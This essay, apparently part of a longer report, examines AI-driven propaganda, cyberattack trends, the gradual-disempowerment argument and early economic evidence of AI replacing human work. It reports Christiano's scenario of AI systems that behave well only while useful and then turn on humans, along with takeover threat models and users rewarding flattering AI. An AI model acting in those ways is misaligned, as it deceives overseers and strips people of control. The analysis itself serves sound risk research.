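Reaching people is also the main difficulty for propagandists who use AI to write fake news. Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations aimed at audiences on six continents, and most of their output drew little or no genuine engagement. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, and hardly anyone seems to have responded. The widest genuine reach came from state media that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-speaking operator broadcast scripts written by Claude on a local radio station every day.

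Anthropic's evidence probably understates how effective these operations can be, because the company stopped several of them before they could build an audience and can't see operations that rely on other companies' models. Even so, the pattern fits the persuasion experiments. AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but it hasn't made people pay attention to it.

There is much less evidence about trust. Forgeries can make people doubt genuine warnings only if they realise they were deceived, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that their participants mostly didn't realise it. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had lied. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert group trusted its chatbot about as much as the other group trusted the ordinary one.

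This suggests that successful manipulation and distrust may not increase together as neatly as they do in the scenario. People who believe every forgery have no reason to doubt the next official announcement, and propagandists have a harder time recruiting people who doubt everything. A society could contain many of both, and exposing a few large deceptions might turn believers into doubters. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and measure their trust in officials and news as well as in a chatbot.

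### Are the attacks compounding?

The NCSC's incident counts are among the best national figures on serious attacks. In the year covered by its 2025 review, it handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents, up from 89 the year before, according to CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*. The number of attacks in the most serious category, those that could badly disrupt essential services, rose by nearly half to 18.

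Most of that increase came before the spread of attacks run largely by AI. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that when Horne updated the figure in 2026, the rate was still about four a week, though most of the incidents now came from hostile states instead of criminals. Better defences may have offset more capable attackers, or the attackers may not yet have made full use of AI. Horne favours the second explanation, at least for the near future. In November he warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. That is a forecast, and the agency's own reasoning is more about the number of incidents than about new kinds of harm. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

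None of these figures includes how long victims took to recover or what comparable attacks cost them from one year to the next. Two countries could both face a steady four incidents a week, with one recovering fully each time while the other's hospitals and councils take a little longer to recover from each attack than from the last. The second country would be in far more danger, as in the earlier worked example.

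## Gradual loss of human influence without attackers

People could also lose control of their future even if they suffered few attacks and recovered from all of them. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a loss, which they call gradual disempowerment. It concerns societal systems, the large structures such as the economy, the state and culture that people shape and that shape their lives. Firms adopt AI because they want lower costs, governments because they want growth and security, and individuals because they want good advice and entertaining company.

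### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Societal systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep the systems in line: deliberate choices such as voting and shopping, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
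4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems influence one another, so a problem in one can worsen problems in the others.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people could become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which would be an existential catastrophe.

The central idea, in the second claim, is that people's interests carry some weight even with those who don't share them, because their work is needed. An employer who cares nothing for his staff still has to pay them or they will leave, and a ruler who despises his subjects still needs them to grow food and fight. This protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

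The sixth claim requires the loss to be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that for this to happen, people must lose their influence and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. They also point out that dependence on AI need not lead to either. If AI runs a country's hospitals, people there depend on AI, but they keep their influence as long as they can replace the system or change its instructions.

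Disempowerment can be relative, where people lose influence but remain well off, or absolute, where they also lose the means to meet their basic needs. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a similar division by Bales, in which AI could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment can happen without domination.

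### The economy

Employers need workers, and workers spend their wages, so firms have reasons both to pay people and to make things people want. AI weakens the reason to pay people whenever it does their job more cheaply. A firm that keeps its human staff out of loyalty may lose customers to one that replaces them with AI. Firms face the same pressure when making decisions, because a manager who checks every recommendation from an AI system will be slower than a rival who approves them all.

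The drift could begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams outperform people working alone, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, important work could move away from what people want while people are still doing part of it.

In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today, through investments or state payments, but most economic activity would be trade between automated firms. In absolute disempowerment, those firms would outbid people for land, energy and other necessities. Suppose a family's income doubles from £30,000 to £60,000, but automated firms bid up the price of land and electricity so much that the family's food, heating and housing rise from £20,000 to £70,000, which it can't afford.

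### The state

States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and mostly obey the law without being forced to. Even a dictator needs police officers who will turn up for work. AI gives governments another source of revenue and other ways to get this work done. Ministers may ask AI what laws to pass, and officials may use it to write and apply them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states might come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized".

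Under relative disempowerment, elections and good public services could continue, but neither voters nor ministers would have much power to change what the state did. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would no longer protect people's property, food supply or lives, and people would have no way to make it do so.

A hypothetical state that taxes only wages and the profits of AI firms illustrates how the incentives might change. All the numbers are invented.

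| Stage | Revenue from wages | Revenue from AI profits | Revenue lost if a tenth of workers stop working | Revenue lost if a tenth of AI firms leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | £90 billion | £10 billion | 9% | 1% |
| Middle | £75 billion | £75 billion | 5% | 5% |
| Late | £15 billion | £285 billion | 0.5% | 9.5% |

At the early stage, a strike by workers would hurt the government much more than AI firms leaving would. At the late stage, a strike would barely affect the government, but if the AI firms threatened to leave unless they got the electricity that a town uses, refusing could cost the government £28.5 billion a year.

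Suppose also that schools cost £20 billion a year, and that without them revenue from wages would be a third lower. Early on, schools bring in £30 billion, so the treasury gains £10 billion from them. At the late stage they bring in £5 billion, so it loses £15 billion. The state then has less financial reason to spend money on its citizens, even though it can afford to spend more. Schools now take about 7 per cent of its revenue, down from 20.

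What happens next depends on whether elections still work, which the example leaves out. Voters could insist on good schools for their own sake, and a rich state might provide better ones than a poor state could. Politicians would then serve people because they had to win votes or because they cared, and no longer because the treasury depended on educated workers.

### Culture

Culture has depended on people to create ideas, pass them on and live by them. An idea that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to die out with them. If AI systems also produce and spread ideas, an idea could flourish even if it harmed every human who believed it. The researcher Tom Davidson (2025), who criticises much of the account in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks this is a great point.

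The incentives are familiar from social media. AI can produce songs, articles and jokes for almost nothing and adapt them to each person, and an AI companion is never busy or bored. In relative disempowerment, people might enjoy this while having little say in which ideas spread. In absolute disempowerment, culture might lead people to neglect their own survival, or become so hard to follow that they don't notice threats to their survival.

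*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because people govern the economy and the state using the values they get from it. It says recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics, changed election results and eroded trust, but the work it cites for this dates from 2014, too early to settle how algorithms affected later elections. The persuasion experiments of 2026 also suggest that a system can be very persuasive in one conversation and still change few minds in everyday use. But culture can affect people without arguing with them, for instance by making decisions taken without AI seem old-fashioned.

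### Why the systems may not correct one another

People often use one system to fix another. Voters get the state to regulate firms, and journalists expose wrongdoing by both. This works as long as at least one system still responds to people.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that when one system stops serving people, the burden will shift to another that may be weakening for the same reason. If people lose their wages, for example, the state could tax AI firms and pay everyone a basic income. People's livelihoods would then depend on the state just as it came to need their taxes and labour less.

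Davidson asks why the state would matter more than it does now, since wages and property already depend on it to enforce the law. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that wages limit the damage from a single loss. A worker can lose her savings and still earn a living, but a pensioner may starve if he loses his pension. This is a good answer for people who would have nothing but the state payment, but it is less convincing for people with property in several countries, who could live on their other assets if one government failed them.

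Correlated failure can make a large difference to the odds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the economy, the state and culture each have a 10 per cent chance of ceasing to serve people. If the three are independent, the chance that all fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. If the failure of the economy raises the chance for each of the others to 50 per cent, the chance that all three fail through this route is

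0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025

or 2.5 per cent, which is 25 times as high.

The same connections could protect people. Davidson asks why three systems that currently serve people wouldn't keep one another doing so. People with money could fund politicians and artists who defend their interests, and the politicians could protect their money. One of the paper's authors replied that culture might change first, if the idea of handing power to AI as quickly as possible became popular. Davidson accepted that this could happen before people lost any economic power. So the connections alone don't determine the direction of change, which depends largely on how fast each system becomes less dependent on people.

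Specialists may find this problem especially hard to see. A comment on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later post on how people respond to the argument, describes a shell game in which each expert expects the solution to come from a system outside their own field. For example, an economist might assume that the state will redistribute wealth, while a political scientist might assume that prosperity will keep voters powerful.

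### Earlier accounts of the same drift

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would make his society better is much harder, because no quick test shows whether he decided well.

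Christiano expects the difference between what is easy to measure and what people want to widen as AI improves. Police forces would reduce reported crimes, eventually by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was having an effect on the world. For a while, people could notice such problems and choose better measures. Later, the systems would become too complicated for people to check unaided, and the automated checkers would also be optimized for something easy to measure.

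This is a detailed version of the fourth claim, and it explains why people might not object in time. Christiano thinks people really would get richer for a while, and that the loss of control would at first look much like ordinary corporate lobbying against the public interest. He doesn't expect the change to take generations, and he says in the comments that the time between people losing the ability to steer and a visible disaster could be quite brief.

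In the second, more violent half of his account, training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while this is useful to them. They would turn against humans as soon as recovery became impossible, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. This half is closer to Kasirzadeh's scenario because it ends with a shock to a society too fragile to withstand it.

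*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical "production web". It begins when software that helps managers run their companies turns out to be able to replace them. Fully automated firms are faster and cheaper, and they prefer to trade with each other because people slow deals down. Mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies eventually form a closed loop that needs nothing from humans. For years the loop provides cheap goods, and most workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. But people gradually stop understanding what the companies are doing. By the time they are sure the companies are causing harm, they rely on them for their basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

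The story makes absolute disempowerment easier to imagine because the firms have no motive to harm anyone. Critch and Russell compare such a web of firms to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. The story's weakest step is the closed loop, in which companies sell only to other companies. Those companies still have owners, and the story doesn't explain why human shareholders would let their firms keep running long after they stopped benefiting from them.

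Andrew Critch has also estimated the probability of a process of this kind, which he calls industrial dehumanization. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gives a 44 per cent chance that it happens between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. This is 80 per cent of his total probability for the process, which implies a total of 55 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues quote a version with 40 and 50 per cent instead of 44 and 55. Both pairs of figures are one researcher's judgements, and neither comes from a model that others could check.

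### Oil money and democracy

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues treat such states as a precedent for what might happen when governments no longer need their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison to AI taxes, arguing that a government that raised most of its money from AI capital would lose its incentive to look after its people.

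Political scientists disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so fewer people demand a say, and that they can also pay for larger security forces.

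Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparing countries can mislead, because a country may have been undemocratic long before anyone found oil there. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency to become less democratic as reliance on oil and minerals grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears in the same data from about 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit before the 1970s. Once governments took control of their oil, the money seems to have helped autocrats stay in power.

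This dispute doesn't establish that states always neglect people they don't need to tax. There is also stronger evidence that oil helps existing dictatorships survive than that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Many of the countries that earn large AI profits may likewise be established democracies before the profits arrive.

But an oil state is a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because it still needs human teachers, soldiers and police. A state with advanced AI might need very few. Given the later study's result, it also matters who collects the money. A government that owned the AI firms might become more independent of its people, but one that had to negotiate with a few private firms might lose power as well.

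Welfare states offer some evidence against the central idea. A commenter on the shell games post asks why modern economies support so many people who don't work. Children, the very old and people with severe disabilities have little economic bargaining power, but many societies spend heavily on them. Another commenter replies that the people who do work care about their relatives. That explanation is plausible, and it shows that usefulness is not the only thing that protects people. But care for relatives would offer less protection if AI did nearly all the work, because the workers would have no human relatives, and the human owners might care mainly about their own families.

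### What happens to wages

The third claim depends on AI making most human work unnecessary, or at least much less valuable. Economists have modelled this directly. Suppose an AI system can do any job as well as a person. Let w be a person's hourly wage and r the cost of getting the same work from AI. No employer has a reason to pay a person more than the AI would cost, so

w ≤ r

If AI can do an hour of someone's work for 50 pence, their hourly wage can't stay above 50 pence for long, however skilled they are. Anyone who lived on wages alone would then need another source of income to survive.

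Before that point, wages can rise or fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh that Kulveit and colleagues discuss, models work as a set of tasks that machines take over in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task humans can. Automation lowers wages by crowding people into the remaining tasks, while investment in machines raises wages by making those tasks more valuable. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If the complexity of human work has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

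In the model, pay could rise for years before it collapsed, which is a reason not to take comfort from good wage figures. The model doesn't show that the limit exists. The inequality above also leaves out that people may keep paying for a human priest, nurse or footballer even when a machine could do the job.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) reaches a different result for wages. In his model, computing power keeps its value because it has other productive uses, so a person can still earn what it would cost to do the same work by computer. Wages need not collapse, but the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero as computing power grows. For example, if people and machines each do 100 units of work at the same pay per unit, workers receive half the income. If machines later do 9,900 units and pay per unit stays the same, workers receive 1 per cent.

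Korinek and Suh's full-automation case could therefore lead to absolute disempowerment for people who have only their labour to sell, while Restrepo's result looks more like relative disempowerment. The outcome for everybody else depends on who owns the machines, and neither model shows that ownership would pass from people to AI.

### Would humans still own everything?

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on AI being misaligned, which roughly means that it doesn't do what people want, or end with power in the hands of a few humans. He accepts that people may stop earning wages. But if AI systems earn none either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and could ask AI to invest for them. If AI systems did earn wages, he suggests, competition between easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them,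 leaving them nothing to save, and governments could tax anything left over.

Davidson makes a similar argument about culture and the state. AI might produce most songs and films, but people with money would still decide what to buy. Ordinary citizens might lose political influence, but the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control, and these leaders would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that a future in which everyone is disempowered despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as one with extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

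Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, he thinks disempowerment could still happen, and it wouldn't necessarily leave a few humans in charge. An AI system that works for a ministry might faithfully serve the ministry as an institution without giving any person in it real power. Similarly, Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in it and can't spend the money. If the AI served the head of government personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship.

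Owning wealth at the start of a major change doesn't guarantee a large share of it afterwards. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned all the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. Another proponent of the argument noted in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. A commenter replied that such rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. These rules better explain how some humans might fall behind others than how all humans might fall behind AI.

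The comparison with kings has a similar weakness. As another commenter pointed out, English kings lost power through force as well as quiet changes in custom. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave up powers partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. That makes royal decline look more like a series of power struggles than a smooth economic process. The comparison still shows that a formal title can outlast the power it once carried.

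Matthew Barnett questions whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad, since few people today regret the decline of the aristocracy. But the aristocrats lost power to other humans, and their grandchildren could share in what followed. If AI systems gained power at the expense of all humans, whether people should welcome the change would depend on what the systems valued and how they treated the people who remained.

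A stronger reply to Davidson is that AI which reliably represents people's interests may be slower or less capable than AI which doesn't, as one of the paper's authors expects. Firms might then use the less reliable kind even if engineers knew how to build the reliable one. A leader might also accept a deal that brought a century of wealth and power and let AI take over afterwards. Each person who took such a deal would pressure rivals to do the same, because those who refused might not keep enough power to protect their longer-term plans.

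That first situation is a form of misalignment by Davidson's definition, so the disagreement is partly about words. Both sides accept that competition could lead people to give power to AI that doesn't fully serve them, but they disagree about how likely this is and whether people could stop it. Davidson thinks AI that is honest on tasks people can check may well be honest on others, and he expects that a slow danger would leave time to respond. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers succeed in aligning AI to its users, and doubts that humans would survive it for long.

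Partly aligned AI might not stay that way for long. In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, while people who had lost the power to correct their systems would soon lose nearly all control. Davidson makes the same point, imagining millions of AI researchers working on the problem at more than a hundred times human speed. This argument is a good reason to doubt a long period of mild drift, but it assumes that people would choose to use better-aligned systems once they had them, which competition might prevent.

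Davidson tests his view by building the strongest opposing case he can. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models. People come to prefer AI that flatters them, and many decide that AI deserves to inherit the future. Countries can't make a deal because none will let a rival's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to verify compliance. In the end, AI gives its users a tiny benefit and takes more than 99 per cent for its own purposes. He finds this scenario more coherent than he expected but still unlikely, partly because people would have strong reasons to prevent it.

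Davidson's objection is most convincing against the claim that loss of influence would spread from most people to everyone. That further step would matter less to people without shares or political connections, who would probably have lost their influence already. A permanent oligarchy could be an existential catastrophe, as Ord's "world in chains" suggests, and Davidson grants that one might arise without anyone trying to seize power. Markets and competition could largely produce it while a small elite let it happen.

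### Removing the people who mean harm

Removing attackers changes very little in the economy. Firms still automate to cut costs, and customers still buy the cheaper product. Most of the production web also remains, because its companies grow by providing things that people want. In their classification of AI risks, Critch and Russell distinguish harm that nobody in particular is responsible for from "willful indifference", in which the makers of an AI system allow widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. Willful indifference is worse conduct, but neither kind of harm requires an attacker.

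Excluding intentional attackers changes the political part of the argument more. Kulveit and colleagues use lobbying, including the history of the tobacco industry, to show how economic power influences the state. A tobacco company that hides the dangers of smoking to keep addicted customers is more like the thief, since it needs them to stay addicted. Without attackers, there would be no companies that knowingly deceive regulators, but others could still honestly tell a government that a new tax would make them move abroad. In the invented state, that threat becomes stronger as revenue shifts to AI. Without the deception, governments might respond sooner and people might lose influence more slowly, but they would probably still lose it.

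Critch's version depends more on what people knowingly accept. He expects extinction because he thinks a powerful and growing fraction of humans will be "okay with that". Some of them might want AI to replace humanity, and the test would exclude any who meant to cause people's deaths, but not those who were merely indifferent. How much of his estimate counts as risk without attackers therefore depends on which group he has in mind and on whether indifference alone would be enough to lead to extinction.

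Absolute disempowerment is the hardest outcome to reach without deliberate harm. People who were losing their food supply would protest. If human officials still controlled the police and the warehouses, they could keep hungry people out only by deliberately using force, and officials who meant no harm would presumably open the doors. For the outcome to occur without deliberate harm, officials must already have lost control, so that an order to release food would have no effect. This could happen in Christiano's story, where leaders one day give an order and find that the automated institutions do not carry it out.

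Under relative disempowerment, people could remain comfortable, vote regularly and own considerable property while their choices mattered less each year. No one would have to use force against them unless they tried to take their influence back.

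## Evidence that AI is replacing human participation

If people are starting to lose influence over societal systems, there should be early signs in ordinary figures on jobs, software, media and government. But these figures tend to mix up AI use, replacement of people by AI, and loss of human influence. For example, a council clerk may use AI to draft letters. The council may then replace two clerks by leaving their posts empty because AI does the work. Residents lose influence only if their complaints stop changing what the council does. None of these steps has to lead to the next. Offices got rid of their typing pools in the twentieth century without weakening voters' influence.

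About half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Replacement of human participation is harder to measure than use, and loss of human influence is much harder still.

### Workers' share of income

American workers received 52.7 per cent of non-farm business output in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the lowest share since the series began in 1947. By a broader measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of all American income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

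Most of the decline in US workers' share of income came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share in the business series was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

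Labour's share can also fall without anyone losing a job. If a firm's output rises from £100 million to £114 million and its wage bill stays at £60 million, labour's share drops from 60 to about 53 per cent. Something like this happened in the third quarter, when output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent while hours worked did not change, and real hourly pay was 0.7 per cent higher than a year earlier. That looks more like Restrepo's model, in which wages hold up while labour's share shrinks, than a collapse in wages. But one good quarter for productivity could have many causes. Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, barely above the 2.2 per cent average since 1947, which would be surprising if AI had already replaced a large part of the workforce.

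Since 1960 the share has fallen by about a fifth of a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would take over two centuries to reach 5 per cent. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires AI to speed up the decline a lot, and these figures don't yet show that it has.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

National averages could hide replacement that affects only some workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for it in monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment by age up to July 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use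 AI to automate tasks, and did not appear in jobs where they mostly use it as an aid.

The comparison accounts for anything that affects a whole firm, such as a drop in sales, but it can't fully exclude causes that affect young programmers more than their colleagues. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, just before chatbots arrived. Firms that cut back often start with new recruits.

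Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found nothing comparable in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They detected no effect of chatbots on either and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

Both studies could be right. The Danish averages cover workers of all ages and stop earlier, so they would largely miss a fall in junior hiring that began later or in another country. I would give the American pattern more weight if it persisted after technology hiring recovered. Both studies also predate the AI agents that companies were using in 2026, so neither is a good guide to their effects.

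### From doing work to supervising it

Armstrong and Shah's group interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers at more than twenty large employers in health care, retail, manufacturing and finance. Where these companies used generative AI, staff moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. For example, some customer service workers stopped talking to customers and started overseeing a bot's conversations with them. Armstrong and Shah compare this to machinists who went from operating a mill by hand to watching it run a program.

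The study found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require. Some tools let novices do work that used to take experience, while others needed supervisors with at least as much expertise as before. Employers had a good deal of choice over the skills required, which counts against the idea that competition forces every firm to make the same choices. But the companies were still experimenting, and competition may leave them less choice once rivals learn which arrangement is cheapest. The sample was also small, and Google partly funded the study.

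One common use of AI may reduce people's influence in a way that job figures don't show. Companies often need to consult lawyers, engineers and other specialists before finishing a product or document. Some now use AI to predict what those specialists would have said, based on their past work. The specialists keep their jobs, but fewer people ask for their opinion, and nobody hears it if they have changed their minds.

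Supervision gives people influence only if they can spot a bad result and stop it. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in a position paper, described in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may pay less attention, and that prolonged automation may weaken the skills they need to supervise it. If firms also hire fewer junior staff, it is unclear where the next generation of competent supervisors would come from.

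### Delegation inside an AI company

AI companies have handed over far more of their work to AI than most firms have. Claude now writes over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions, according to the company's stock market filing, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

The share of code that AI writes does not measure the share of engineers' work that it does. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offered a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Engineers also spend time on work other than writing code. If writing code took up 40 per cent of their week and AI reduced that to nothing, the same work would still take 60 per cent as long, so output would rise by about two thirds.

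Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure AI's role across all of the company's research and development. Anthropic had its own models rate this work on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. By this estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, and collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

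Claude models were therefore judging Claude's contribution, which is a reason for caution even if they judged it fairly. The result also depends on where the line between collaborating and leading is drawn. If much of the work was just below that line in March, a modest improvement could have moved much of it across, and the jump from 1 to 26 per cent would overstate the improvement.

Decisions about what to do next are better evidence of who is directing the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal experiment in which Claude matched a human researcher's judgement at difficult points 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Oversight has also changed. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. The company screened every action before it took effect and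 blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A person who spent one second on each decision would need more than thirty years to check them all, so software presumably does most of the screening.

The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Outsiders can't easily check these findings because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

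AI use at an AI company is a poor guide to AI use in the rest of the economy, because the company has advantages that a school or a court lacks. Anthropic (2025) describes its own staff as among the earliest adopters. Much of their work is software, which computers can test automatically, and they can adapt the model to their own needs.

Anthropic also has an unusually strong reason to delegate work to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that having AI build better AI is the core of the business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, Anthropic itself reports the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Yet under the same filing, a special share leaves the founders in control more or less indefinitely. Claude has taken over a great deal of the work without taking any formal power from them,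 which fits Davidson's view that influence may end up with a few people rather than with AI.

### Companions, advice and online content

Many people turn to AI outside work, where they don't need it to keep up with competitors. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. Most users still spent more time with friends than with AI companions. These figures don't show that AI is replacing friendships, because some teenagers may have tried a companion only once, and even regular use may add to friendships instead of replacing them.

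*Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out less relevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three dangers: that users would come away with false beliefs, let AI make moral judgements for them, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. The filter also removed users with malicious intent, so the study comes close to applying the removal test to the user's side of the conversation.

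Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up some 40 per cent of the traffic.

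Some users asked a chatbot for ready-to-send romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and seem to have sent them unchanged. A few later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs or acted on them appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions at odds with the user's values appeared in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

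The ratings could also err in the other direction and overstate the rate. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a conversation that the human rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" would meet that standard. Small errors matter when events are this rare. A rater that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 ordinary conversations would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent even if there were no real cases.

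Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which is more worrying than the rates of such conversations. A company that trained its model on this approval could make the problem worse while trying only to please its customers. Among conversations with user feedback, those with this potential also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people giving feedback may have changed.

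Stanford researchers found that users set the direction in nearly three quarters of their conversations with Claude and usually adapted its answers instead of copying them, according to a report carried by Webull.

AI's share of published writing is much larger than its share of personal decisions. The marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 English-language web articles through an AI detector and estimated in 2025 that about half of new articles were mainly AI-generated. The detector also flagged about 4 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT, an error rate far too low to explain the result. But Graphite found that humans still wrote most of the articles people reach through Google. Unread articles have little effect on culture, so it would be more useful to count what people read than what is published.

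### Officials and lawmakers

In published measurements, governments use AI mainly for writing and office work. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 officials used an AI assistant and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that time savings made the department more productive. Neither result is evidence that the state needs fewer officials yet.

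Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used changes in word frequencies to estimate the share of text written with AI's help. By late 2024, it was about 14 per cent in United Nations press releases and about 18 per cent in complaints that Americans sent to their financial consumer regulator. AI may have increased the complainants' influence by helping them put their grievances in terms that an official would act on.

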